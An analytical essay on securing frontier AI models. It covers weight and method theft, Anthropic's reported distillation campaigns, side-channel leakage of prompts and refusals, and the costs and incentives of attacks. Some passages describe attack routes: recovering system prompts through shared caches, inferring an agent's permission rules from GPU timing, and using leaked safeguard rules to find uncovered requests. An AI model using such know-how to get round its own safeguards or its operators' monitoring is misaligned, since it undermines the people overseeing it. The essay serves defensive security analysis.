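The final layer turns a language model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. In a model that uses 8,192 numbers per token and chooses from 128,000 tokens, this layer has about a billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of the weights in a trillion-weight model. It can't answer questions by itself, but its dimensions reveal how many numbers the model uses per token, which a developer may want to keep secret. Earlier layers are harder to recover because their results go through many more calculations before they affect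 an answer.

Knowledge of a developer's algorithms can make building a model much cheaper, though it doesn't give a thief a working one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods could cut its computing needs to about an eighth by catching up. This estimate overstates the value of stealing secrets, since some of the progress was public and the thief would still need chips, data and people who can use the ideas.

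A single page describing a training method would cross the GH200 channel in about three seconds. Limits on outgoing data do not stop a leak that small, and a spy may need only a glimpse of somebody's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that knowledge of training methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers.

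Their main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing up projects so that few people know the whole method and few machines hold it. They define five insight security levels, modelled on RAND's levels for weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice, and the third adds formal classification of data and programmes to guard against insider threats. The fourth and fifth may require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, possibly with government help. Researchers who can't talk freely to each other work more slowly, so these levels could slow a developer's progress more than comparable protection for its weights would.

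A developer can set different security levels for model weights and algorithmic knowledge, but it must still secure the weights adequately to protect the knowledge, because someone who obtains the weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and other American companies object when competitors use fake accounts to distil their models without permission.

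In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mostly targeted its reasoning, coding and use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

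Anthropic reported much larger campaigns later in the year. In a letter seen by Reuters (2026), it attributed 28.8 million exchanges to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. In September it attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic also attributed more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February.

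| Company accused | Disclosed in 2026 | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | More than 151 million |
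| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | More than 12 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures may count some exchanges twice. The figures are also allegations by the company that lost the data. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American policy organisation SCSP, notes that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

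If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes of text, 151 million exchanges would come to roughly 600 gigabytes, more than half the size of the terabyte model's weights. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped these exchanges, because the service exists to send answers to customers.

Per-account limits might do more, depending on how many exchanges an attacker runs through each account. The campaign disclosed in June averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. The one disclosed in September peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Those accounts all used the same fixed prompt, which helped Anthropic identify them as one operation.

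On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said that its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* cautions that these results come from Anthropic's own evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will work. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake.

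Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. China rejects the claims and has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

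### How much ability the campaigns transferred

The size of a campaign doesn't show how much the student model learned. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not precisely quantify them. MiniMax's quick switch to a newer Claude model suggests that it found the answers useful, but doesn't show how useful they were.

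The three US agencies go further and describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They say it shortens development and saves money, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. Part of their evidence is hard to reconcile with their own dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

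Benchmarks provide only indirect evidence. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. It estimates that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Earlier distillation may have contributed, but SCSP also credits real engineering progress in China and says the index can't separate the two.

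Brown and colleagues report that, in earlier research, models distilled through an API usually performed significantly worse than the originals. Companies may have narrowed the gap since. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that Chinese developers were combining distilled reasoning with other artificial training data, large-scale data cleaning and further training based on preferences. Combining these methods also makes it harder to isolate the effect of distillation. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

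Anthropic says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, extracted hacking abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American assessment centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. The rating does not measure how much of that capability GLM-5.3 learned from Claude.

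Even a successful distillation produces a different model from the original. The new model may have gaps wherever the attacker didn't ask the original enough questions, and the attacker needs its own base model and the computing power to train it. Someone who steals the weights gets all the original's abilities, including those nobody thought to test, and can run the model without the developer's oversight.

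### What stolen inference data would add

A distiller who could read other customers' traffic inside a data centre would get some data that an ordinary API account doesn't provide, and the most valuable is probably hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune, Anthropic wrote in a blog post that transcripts of Claude's reasoning are the most valuable data for distillers, and its new safeguards are designed to protect them. Those safeguards control what an account can obtain through the service, so they would not stop a thief from copying a transcript from a server's memory or a log.

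The thief might also get material that a gateway would remove from a reply before the customer sees it, if the copy is taken earlier. If developers follow the agencies' advice and alter their answers to suspected distillers, the answers they give to genuine customers become more valuable. A thief would have no account to ban, no usage limit and no bill to pay. Anthropic traced the other campaigns from suspicious requests, but it could not have traced this kind that way because the requests would have come from real customers.

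Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which makes distillation hard to stop. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed some of their own customers' conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. According to Exame, some of the conversations contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments.

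A covert channel could carry a useful amount of this material, even though it would take decades to send the weights. At 8,100 bits per second, it could send about 22,000 four-kilobyte exchanges a day. Sending the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would take about a week, or about ten weeks if hidden reasoning made each one ten times as long. The attacker would still need a malicious program with access to other customers' traffic. The channel would also carry less than 1 per cent of the daily volume that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba at its peak.

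Stolen conversations are also harder to use for distillation because the thief can't choose the questions. A developer that wants to copy Claude's skill at fixing software can send it thousands of carefully chosen programming problems through an API, whereas a thief has to search the stolen conversations for whatever programming problems other users happened to send.

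## What leaked prompts and model behaviour can reveal

Stolen conversations are useful to intelligence services as well as to companies training rival models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on hostile groups that had used Claude over the previous eight months. According to *Iran, China and a Yemeni Missile Cell All Tried to Weaponize Claude* (2026), an account of the report on the conservative news site RedState, an Iran-linked group used Claude to help build handbooks for tracking American ships, aircraft and personnel. A team in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets. When a test apparently failed, the team returned within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

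Anthropic runs the service, so it could see the prompts and the accounts that sent them. A neighbour on the same hardware or an observer on the network would usually get much less, perhaps the length of a reply, a likely topic or a sign that the model refused. The argument that such partial leakage threatens national security has four premises:

1. Military, intelligence and other sensitive institutions use models on infrastructure that they share with outsiders.
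2. An adversary can tell which institution a fragment came from.
3. Fragments that mean little separately add up to useful intelligence.
4. The adversary has no cheaper way to learn the same thing.

The argument needs all four.

### Government use of frontier models

The US government uses frontier models for many kinds of work, but most publicly known deployments run on systems separate from those the public uses.

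In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses more than 400 pages of contract documents to show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting, logistics and military intelligence. All four contracts also provide for a two-way exchange of data, so some military information may reach the companies by agreement.

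The department's main AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million staff used it in its first five months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems holding sensitive but unclassified data.

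The models on the portal are modified versions of the public ones (Breaking Defense, 2026). A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that controlled unclassified information "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers had to build a separate environment. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that the data stays in the government environment and is not used to train public models. The NSA looks for ways that attackers could get into such an environment or the model could get out.

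Classified work is further removed from the public services. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is developing its AI tools for combat separately from GenAI.mil. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Reuters counted seven companies, while *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists an eighth, Oracle, which runs ten cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers.

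Claude was on classified networks earlier. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* cites a June 2024 statement by Anthropic that it was the first company to deploy frontier models there. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use.

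Intelligence agencies use these models too. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's advanced cyber model. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a claim that the NSA used the model for hacking. If those sessions ran on a dedicated system, no outside tenant could have observed them by sharing the hardware.

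Other agencies can use Anthropic's Fable 5.1 through Claude for Government, which meets FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud services (FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). By December, vetted public-sector security teams could also use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

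The evidence on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, is much more general. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues write in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that organisations are rapidly building AI into critical economic, governmental and national security functions. This doesn't show whether a power company's prompts go to a dedicated system or to servers shared with other customers.

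The first premise is therefore weakest for the most secret work. It is more plausible for defence suppliers, university laboratories and officials in a hurry, who may use an ordinary commercial chatbot. Separate systems also have many users. GenAI.mil, for example, is meant to serve more than 3 million people, most of whom have no reason to see one another's documents.

### Tying a fragment to an institution

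An internet provider knows which customer opened a connection, so the observer that McDonald and Bar Or describe could link a suspected topic to an internet address. If the address belongs to a ministry, the observer can identify the institution but not the person.

A co-tenant has a harder task because it may not know who sent a request. In the cross-GPU study by Song and colleagues, the attacker could detect some refusals by timing its own memory reads, but it had no access to the victim's service or accounts. If the neighbouring GPU belongs to a chatbot company, a refused request could have come from any of the company's customers. Identifying the sender among 1,000 equally active customers takes about ten bits of information, and learning whether a request was refused provides at most one.

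Text is easier to attribute than the length of a reply because it often contains names. A stolen prompt that mentions a unit, a ship or an internal project may identify its sender even if the thief has no account records.

Separate government systems make leaks less likely, but they also make any leak more informative because its source is easier to identify. Everyone who uses GenAI.mil works for or with the Defense Department, so an adversary who got a signal out of that environment would already know which department it came from.

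### Fragments as a mosaic

An OpenAI official told Nextgov that military logistics staff could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transport requirements. An adversary would learn little from one such request, but might infer that a deployment was coming from a hundred about the same port in the same week.

In American secrecy law, this is called the mosaic theory. David Pozen examined it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes his definition: pieces of information that are of little or no use individually "can take on added significance" in combination.

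US courts have accepted the theory as a reason for secrecy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one appeals court relied on it to let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of detainees. Another upheld the closure of immigration hearings to the press and public. It reasoned that terrorists could learn what investigators had not yet discovered even from the absence of evidence at a public hearing.

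That reasoning has few limits, which worries critics. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that small facts can become significant in combination, but notes that people usually use the theory to argue for a particular decision. Pozen considered it especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Davis, a secrecy researcher, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for governments to justify withholding almost anything they consider dangerous.

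The same objection applies to leaks from data centres. It is easy to claim that the length of a model's reply might one day give an adversary the last piece of information it needs. To make that claim convincing, someone has to specify which fragments the adversary collects, what it could infer from them and how often that inference would be wrong.

Traffic analysis is a more concrete precedent. It means studying who communicates, when and how much, without reading the messages. In both world wars, armies used the volume and origin of enemy radio traffic to work out where units were and when they might move.

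American courts have considered modern versions of the same technique. In a case about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, Judge Richard Leon found that records which once gave a few scattered details about a person now give a full and constantly updated picture. In another case, the court held that police who tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month could learn far more than any single journey would reveal.

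However, phone records include phone numbers, and the police knew whose car they were following, so each observation was already linked to the same person. A network observer who follows one address for months can link observations in a similar way, but a co-tenant that detects a refusal on a busy server can't assume the next refusal involves the same user.

The law professor Orin Kerr has asked how a court should decide when separate observations have become a mosaic that reveals more than each does alone. When the observations are a model's refusals, that point can be estimated.

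### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and refuses 1 per cent of them. An attacker has a detector that correctly identifies 95.5 per cent of refusals and 95.5 per cent of ordinary answers. On average, it flags 95.5 of the 100 refusals, but it also wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary answers, or 445.5. Only about 18 per cent of the 541 flagged responses are real refusals.

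A second flag helps a great deal if the attacker can link both flags to the same underlying fact, such as one user's repeated attempts to get the same forbidden answer. Each flag multiplies the odds of a real refusal by 0.955 ÷ 0.045, or about 21. The odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to about 1 to 5 after one flag and about 4.5 to 1 after two, a probability of 82 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two flags are independent, and they may not be. Song and colleagues' detector treats short replies as refusals. A harmless question with a one-line answer will probably get a short reply the second time too, and the detector will wrongly flag it again. A topic classifier on the network would provide more independent evidence, but the attacker would then need access to both places and a way to match the records.

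The 95.5 per cent is the study's best result, from a very small model. The same calculation gives much weaker results for the 65 and 82 per cent that the attack scored on a larger one:

| Detector's accuracy | Flags per 10,000 requests | Real refusals among them | Chance that a flag is right | Chance after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3,530 | 65 | 2% | 3% |
| 82% | 1,864 | 82 | 4% | 17% |
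| 95.5% | 541 | 96 | 18% | 82% |

Even the figure of 18 per cent is uncertain. The best result came from 44 prompts, half of each kind, and a score of 95.5 per cent means two mistakes. If both were false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 2 in 22. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce about 900 false alarms and 100 correct flags, so only a tenth of the flags would be right. If both mistakes were missed refusals, the test produced no false alarms, and nearly every flag might be right.

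Refusals may also be rarer on military systems, which would make each flag less reliable. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that the final agreement has no such clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If a model refused only one request in 1,000, about 2 per cent of the flags from the 95.5 per cent detector would be correct.

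An attacker can learn more from the number of flags than from any single flag. If the share of refused requests doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of flags would rise from 541 to 632. Chance alone would usually move the count by only about 23, so an attacker watching a system with a known owner could notice that something had changed, even though most of the flags would still be wrong.

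The attacker could also misread an increase in the count. If the detector's error rate rose from 4.5 to 5.4 per cent, the count would increase by almost the same amount without any change in refusals. A busy week of questions with short answers would also raise the count. An attacker who can't check the detector against known requests can't easily tell these explanations apart.

### The case for ignoring coarse leakage

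There is a good case that signs such as refusals and reply lengths are too weak to matter. When a model refuses 1 per cent of requests, learning whether it refused provides an average of only about 0.08 bits per request. The 95.5 per cent detector captures about half of that. A refusal also doesn't show what the user wanted, and models sometimes refuse harmless requests.

The attacks also need favourable conditions. Song and colleagues' method fails when requests overlap, as they constantly do on a large service. NVIDIA dismissed another leak as coarse-grained.

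Attackers can often get better information with less effort than a side channel requires. A stolen password gives them whole conversations, with names and dates. RAND's experts estimated that an amateur using social engineering was more likely to succeed in stealing model weights than a crime syndicate using a side channel. Those estimates suggest that a sensible attacker who wanted conversations would also try social engineering first.

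Some of what the fragments might reveal is already public. The Pentagon announces which models it uses, how many people use them and how sensitive their data may be. The results of secret tests can also become public through ordinary politics. At a Senate hearing in June, Mark Warner cited the head of the NSA as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that an official then told the press the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems.

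These points are persuasive for an attacker who would have to start from nothing. They are weaker for an internet provider, a data-centre operator or a host government that already has access, because it can keep watching for months at little extra cost. Passive observation can also be harder to notice than phishing. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the victim's model produced 3.06 tokens per second whether or not the attacker was measuring it. (On an otherwise idle server, the attacker would have to create extra memory traffic, which an operator might see.)

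Such an adversary would probably use coarse signs to choose targets. A sudden increase in activity on a government system may show which building, network or employee is worth targeting with a more expensive operation, even though it won't disclose a plan. There is no well-documented public case of a state using leaks from an AI data centre this way, so this is an inference from how intelligence services have used radio and telephone traffic.

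The case for ignoring coarse leakage does not apply to leaks of content. Some participants in an Anthropic pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst had used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days. A few kilobytes from the transcript of such a review might describe an unrepaired flaw, which could be enough for an attacker to break in.

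### Safeguards and hazardous tests

Leaked prompts can also affect safety by exposing how developers control their models. A system prompt may list forbidden subjects, describe the tools an agent can use or set out when it must ask for permission. Separate filters may have their own instructions and examples. Somebody who knew these rules could look for requests the rules don't cover and test many versions privately before trying one on the real service.

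The evidence for this harm is indirect. Researchers have recovered parts of system prompts through shared caches and inferred an agent's permission rule from GPU timing, but only in laboratory tests. A customer can also probe a model's limits without a leak, by asking questions and noting the refusals, or try to get the model to repeat its instructions. A leak through shared hardware helps an attacker most when the rules belong to a private system that they can't query.

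Attackers may not need to defeat a model's safeguards if they can switch to a model with weaker ones. Anthropic's September report describes researchers with a state-backed grant, whose work was for a military research institute, asking Claude to help make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, and the researchers took the work to a competing model with weaker safeguards, as RedState recounts. In that case, access to the competing model would have been more useful to them than a leaked copy of Claude's rules.

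The refused requests were themselves sensitive because they showed what a military institute was trying to do. Anthropic learned this as the provider, but a thief with access to its logs could have learned it too, and might have found ideas to copy.

Material from safety tests may be more dangerous. Developers and government testers ask models for help with biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, then grade the answers. They may switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can really do. The resulting transcripts could contain technical help that the public version of the model would withhold.

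Test questions about weapons can be hazardous even without the answers. Experts who write them tend to concentrate on the steps that stop most people, so a collection of questions may show a novice where the obstacles are. Nuclear specialists with access to classified information have to be especially careful, because the wording of a question may suggest which details matter.

Leaked questions could also make the test unreliable. A developer that obtained them could train its model to refuse those exact questions while the model still answered similar ones, which would make it look safer than it was. This could also happen by accident if somebody posted the questions online and a developer collected them with other training data.

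At four kilobytes each, 1,000 questions and answers take up four megabytes. The fastest covert channel in the earlier comparison, at 8,500 bits per second, could transmit them in about an hour, although a malicious program would first need access to the files. Side channels are much less of a threat, because a cache attack mostly confirms questions the attacker already knows.

An observer might still notice that a test was under way, but would learn nothing about its questions. If a model refused half of 1,000 hazardous prompts, the 95.5 per cent detector would raise about 500 flags, compared with about 54 for 1,000 ordinary requests. If the testers had switched off the safeguards, there would be few refusals to detect.

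These harms from leaked tests are inferred. The best-documented example of sensitive test results is Mythos's work on classified systems, which the public learned about from a senator and an official. A leak of the full test records would have been far more damaging than their remarks, because an adversary could have learned which weaknesses to exploit.

### Signs of an unreleased model

An observer might also discover that a developer is running a model it hasn't announced, because a new model may use a different amount of memory, produce tokens at a different speed or start its calculations at different intervals. Competitors could use this to anticipate a release, and a spy could use it to work out which site holds the newest weights.

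No experiment described in the earlier sections shows that this would work on a frontier model. The attacks that identify models choose from a known list, so they might mistake a new model for the most similar one on it. The attacker would need a detector that could flag a model as not on the list. Even then, an unfamiliar pattern might come from a software update, a different chip or a change in how the service groups its requests.

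Knowing when and where a model is running could strengthen the inference. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press. An adversary that saw an unfamiliar model on a known testing system might conclude that its launch was a few weeks away, although the developer could delay or cancel the launch after a bad test result.

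Developers disclose some of this information themselves. In September, Anthropic's head of public-sector business told a conference that Mythos and Opus would become available "on the high side", which generally means in classified environments, FedScoop reported. She didn't say which data centres would hold them. Their location is more valuable to a spy who wants the weights, and measurements from inside a building might help to uncover it.

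## How a frontier model's value changes the threat

How hard an attacker will try to find the newest weights depends on what the weights are worth to that attacker. A company may want to sell access to the model, a government may want to catch up with a rival, and a criminal may want help breaking into banks. A model's commercial value is the money it cost to make and the money it can earn, its strategic value is the lead it gives a state, and its harmful value is the damage someone could do with it without its safeguards.

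### Commercial, strategic and harmful value

Estimates of what it costs to produce a model's weights vary widely, partly because they count different things. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in use, measures the computing budget for a state-of-the-art model in millions of dollars. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, puts the compute, data and labour for frontier weights at hundreds of millions. Gekker and colleagues write that weights represent billions of dollars in research and development, a figure that probably includes failed experiments and earlier models.

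Revenue gives a better idea of what a model can earn. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period. A thief would not earn that revenue with the weights alone, because it also depends on chips, staff and customers who trust the company.

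Strategic value is harder to express in money. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that governments now view advanced AI systems as national assets, not just commercial software. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's power in AI by its total computing capacity and the number of frontier models it has, including how many belong to the newest generation. It compares models to combat aircraft, because a country that buys its jets abroad can't count on getting the next generation. Stolen weights would add one model to the thief's total, but the thief would have to steal again when a better one came out. Clancy and Naugle describe these measures as notional and have not yet calculated them for any country.

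China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On that measure, stealing the best American model could give China a one-time gain of about half a year.

A model's value for causing harm depends on what it can do. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) says that Anthropic considered Mythos 5's cyber abilities hazardous enough to slow its release. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly held emergency briefings for bank executives about the risks of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because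 tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The three values do not always rise together, so a model's revenue is a poor guide to how hard a state will try to steal it. A model that is very good at answering customer complaints could make a lot of money without interesting an intelligence service. The model that spies most want may earn little because its developer holds it back as too dangerous.

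### When an attack pays

In a simple model, an attack is worthwhile when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the attacker and C is the cost of the attack. Dividing both sides by p shows that the weights must be worth more than C ÷ p. An attack that costs $10 million and works one time in 20, for example, pays only if the weights are worth more than $200 million to the attacker.

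The table compares four attacks. The costs of the bribe, the hacking operation and the top-priority operation are the upper limits of RAND's budgets for OC3, OC4 and OC5. All the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative attack | Cost | Chance of success | Weights must be worth more than | Average gain or loss if worth $500 million | Average gain or loss if worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
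| Bribe a technician | $1 million | 2% | $50 million | +$9 million | +$99 million |
| Hack the developer for a year | $10 million | 5% | $200 million | +$15 million | +$240 million |
| Tamper with hardware before delivery | $100 million | 10% | $1 billion | −$50 million | +$400 million |
| Run a top-priority state operation | $1 billion | 25% | $4 billion | −$875 million | +$250 million |

When the weights are worth $500 million, only the bribe and the hacking operation are profitable. At $5 billion, all four attacks are profitable, and tampering with hardware is the most profitable. The top-priority operation is still a worse choice than tampering at that value, because it costs $900 million more and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the weights are worth more than $6 billion.

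To cancel out a tenfold rise in a model's value, a defender would have to make every attack ten times as expensive or a tenth as likely to succeed. Defences that were adequate for last year's model may therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if they are just as strong as before.

Commercial success can also make a model's weights easier to steal. *CloakLM* points out that a developer serving many users has to run its model on rented accelerators in shared data centres across many locations, using the same weights for millions of requests. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, ten independent sites would have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

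The attacker may also face punishment, which adds another term:

p × V > C + q × L

Here q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and L is what the attacker would then lose. In the hardware example, a 30 per cent chance of a $2 billion penalty would add $600 million to the expected cost and turn the average gain of $400 million into a loss of $200 million. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI as the top priority in AI security. But deterrence depends on q, which is small if the victim never notices the theft.

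V also depends on the attacker's alternatives, because the weights are worth only what they add to abilities the attacker could get another way, such as through distillation. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

If the committee is right, Chinese developers already have part of what stolen weights would give them. Stronger safeguards against distillation could then give a developer more reason to steal the weights, because it could no longer copy the model through its answers.

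The calculation is only a rough guide to how states behave. Governments don't put a price on every secret, and an intelligence service may run out of skilled people before it runs out of money. The calculation is more useful for judging whether the threat will grow or shrink than for predicting a particular attack.

### Why developers may spend too little on security

A developer has to consider its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest because part of the harm from a breach falls on others, including harm to national security and to competitors.

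Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, and that a security programme costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. On average, the programme would save the developer $100 million a year (5 per cent of $2 billion), so a company that considered only its own losses wouldn't buy it. Society as a whole would save an average of $1 billion a year, more than three times the programme's cost.

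Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning concerns safety incidents in general, but a cyberattack using a stolen model would probably count as one, so one company's weak security could harm its competitors.

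Competition adds to the problem because security work can take time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimates that opening three months late would cost about $178 million over the site's life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. The same loss would apply if the owner delayed opening to inspect the hardware or rebuild the network, although the study isn't about security. IAPS recommends designing security in from the start, partly because adding it later costs more.

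A reasonable objection to this argument is that the developers themselves have a great deal to lose. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value is expected to exceed $1 trillion. In the example above, the security programme is worth buying once the developer's own loss exceeds $6 billion, only 0.6 per cent of $1 trillion. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so at least one developer has accepted a commercial cost for security.

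Secrecy weakens this objection, because a theft that investors never hear about won't lower the share price. If news of a theft would cut the company's value by $10 billion, but the theft has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, which is too little to justify the programme. Developers also have some control over what becomes public. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

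The theory explains why developers might spend too little on security, but it doesn't show how much they spend or how much would be enough. IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so extra money wouldn't guarantee success either. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. Gekker and colleagues recommend public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially. Their paper discloses that some of them work for a company that sells AI security services and could benefit from such spending.

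### What a thief gains

Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them can use the model without the developer monitoring them. Anthropic would have seen none of the Yemeni rocket team's prompts, for example, if the team had run a stolen copy on its own servers. A developer can ban an account or fix a flaw in its own service, but it can't switch off a stolen copy.

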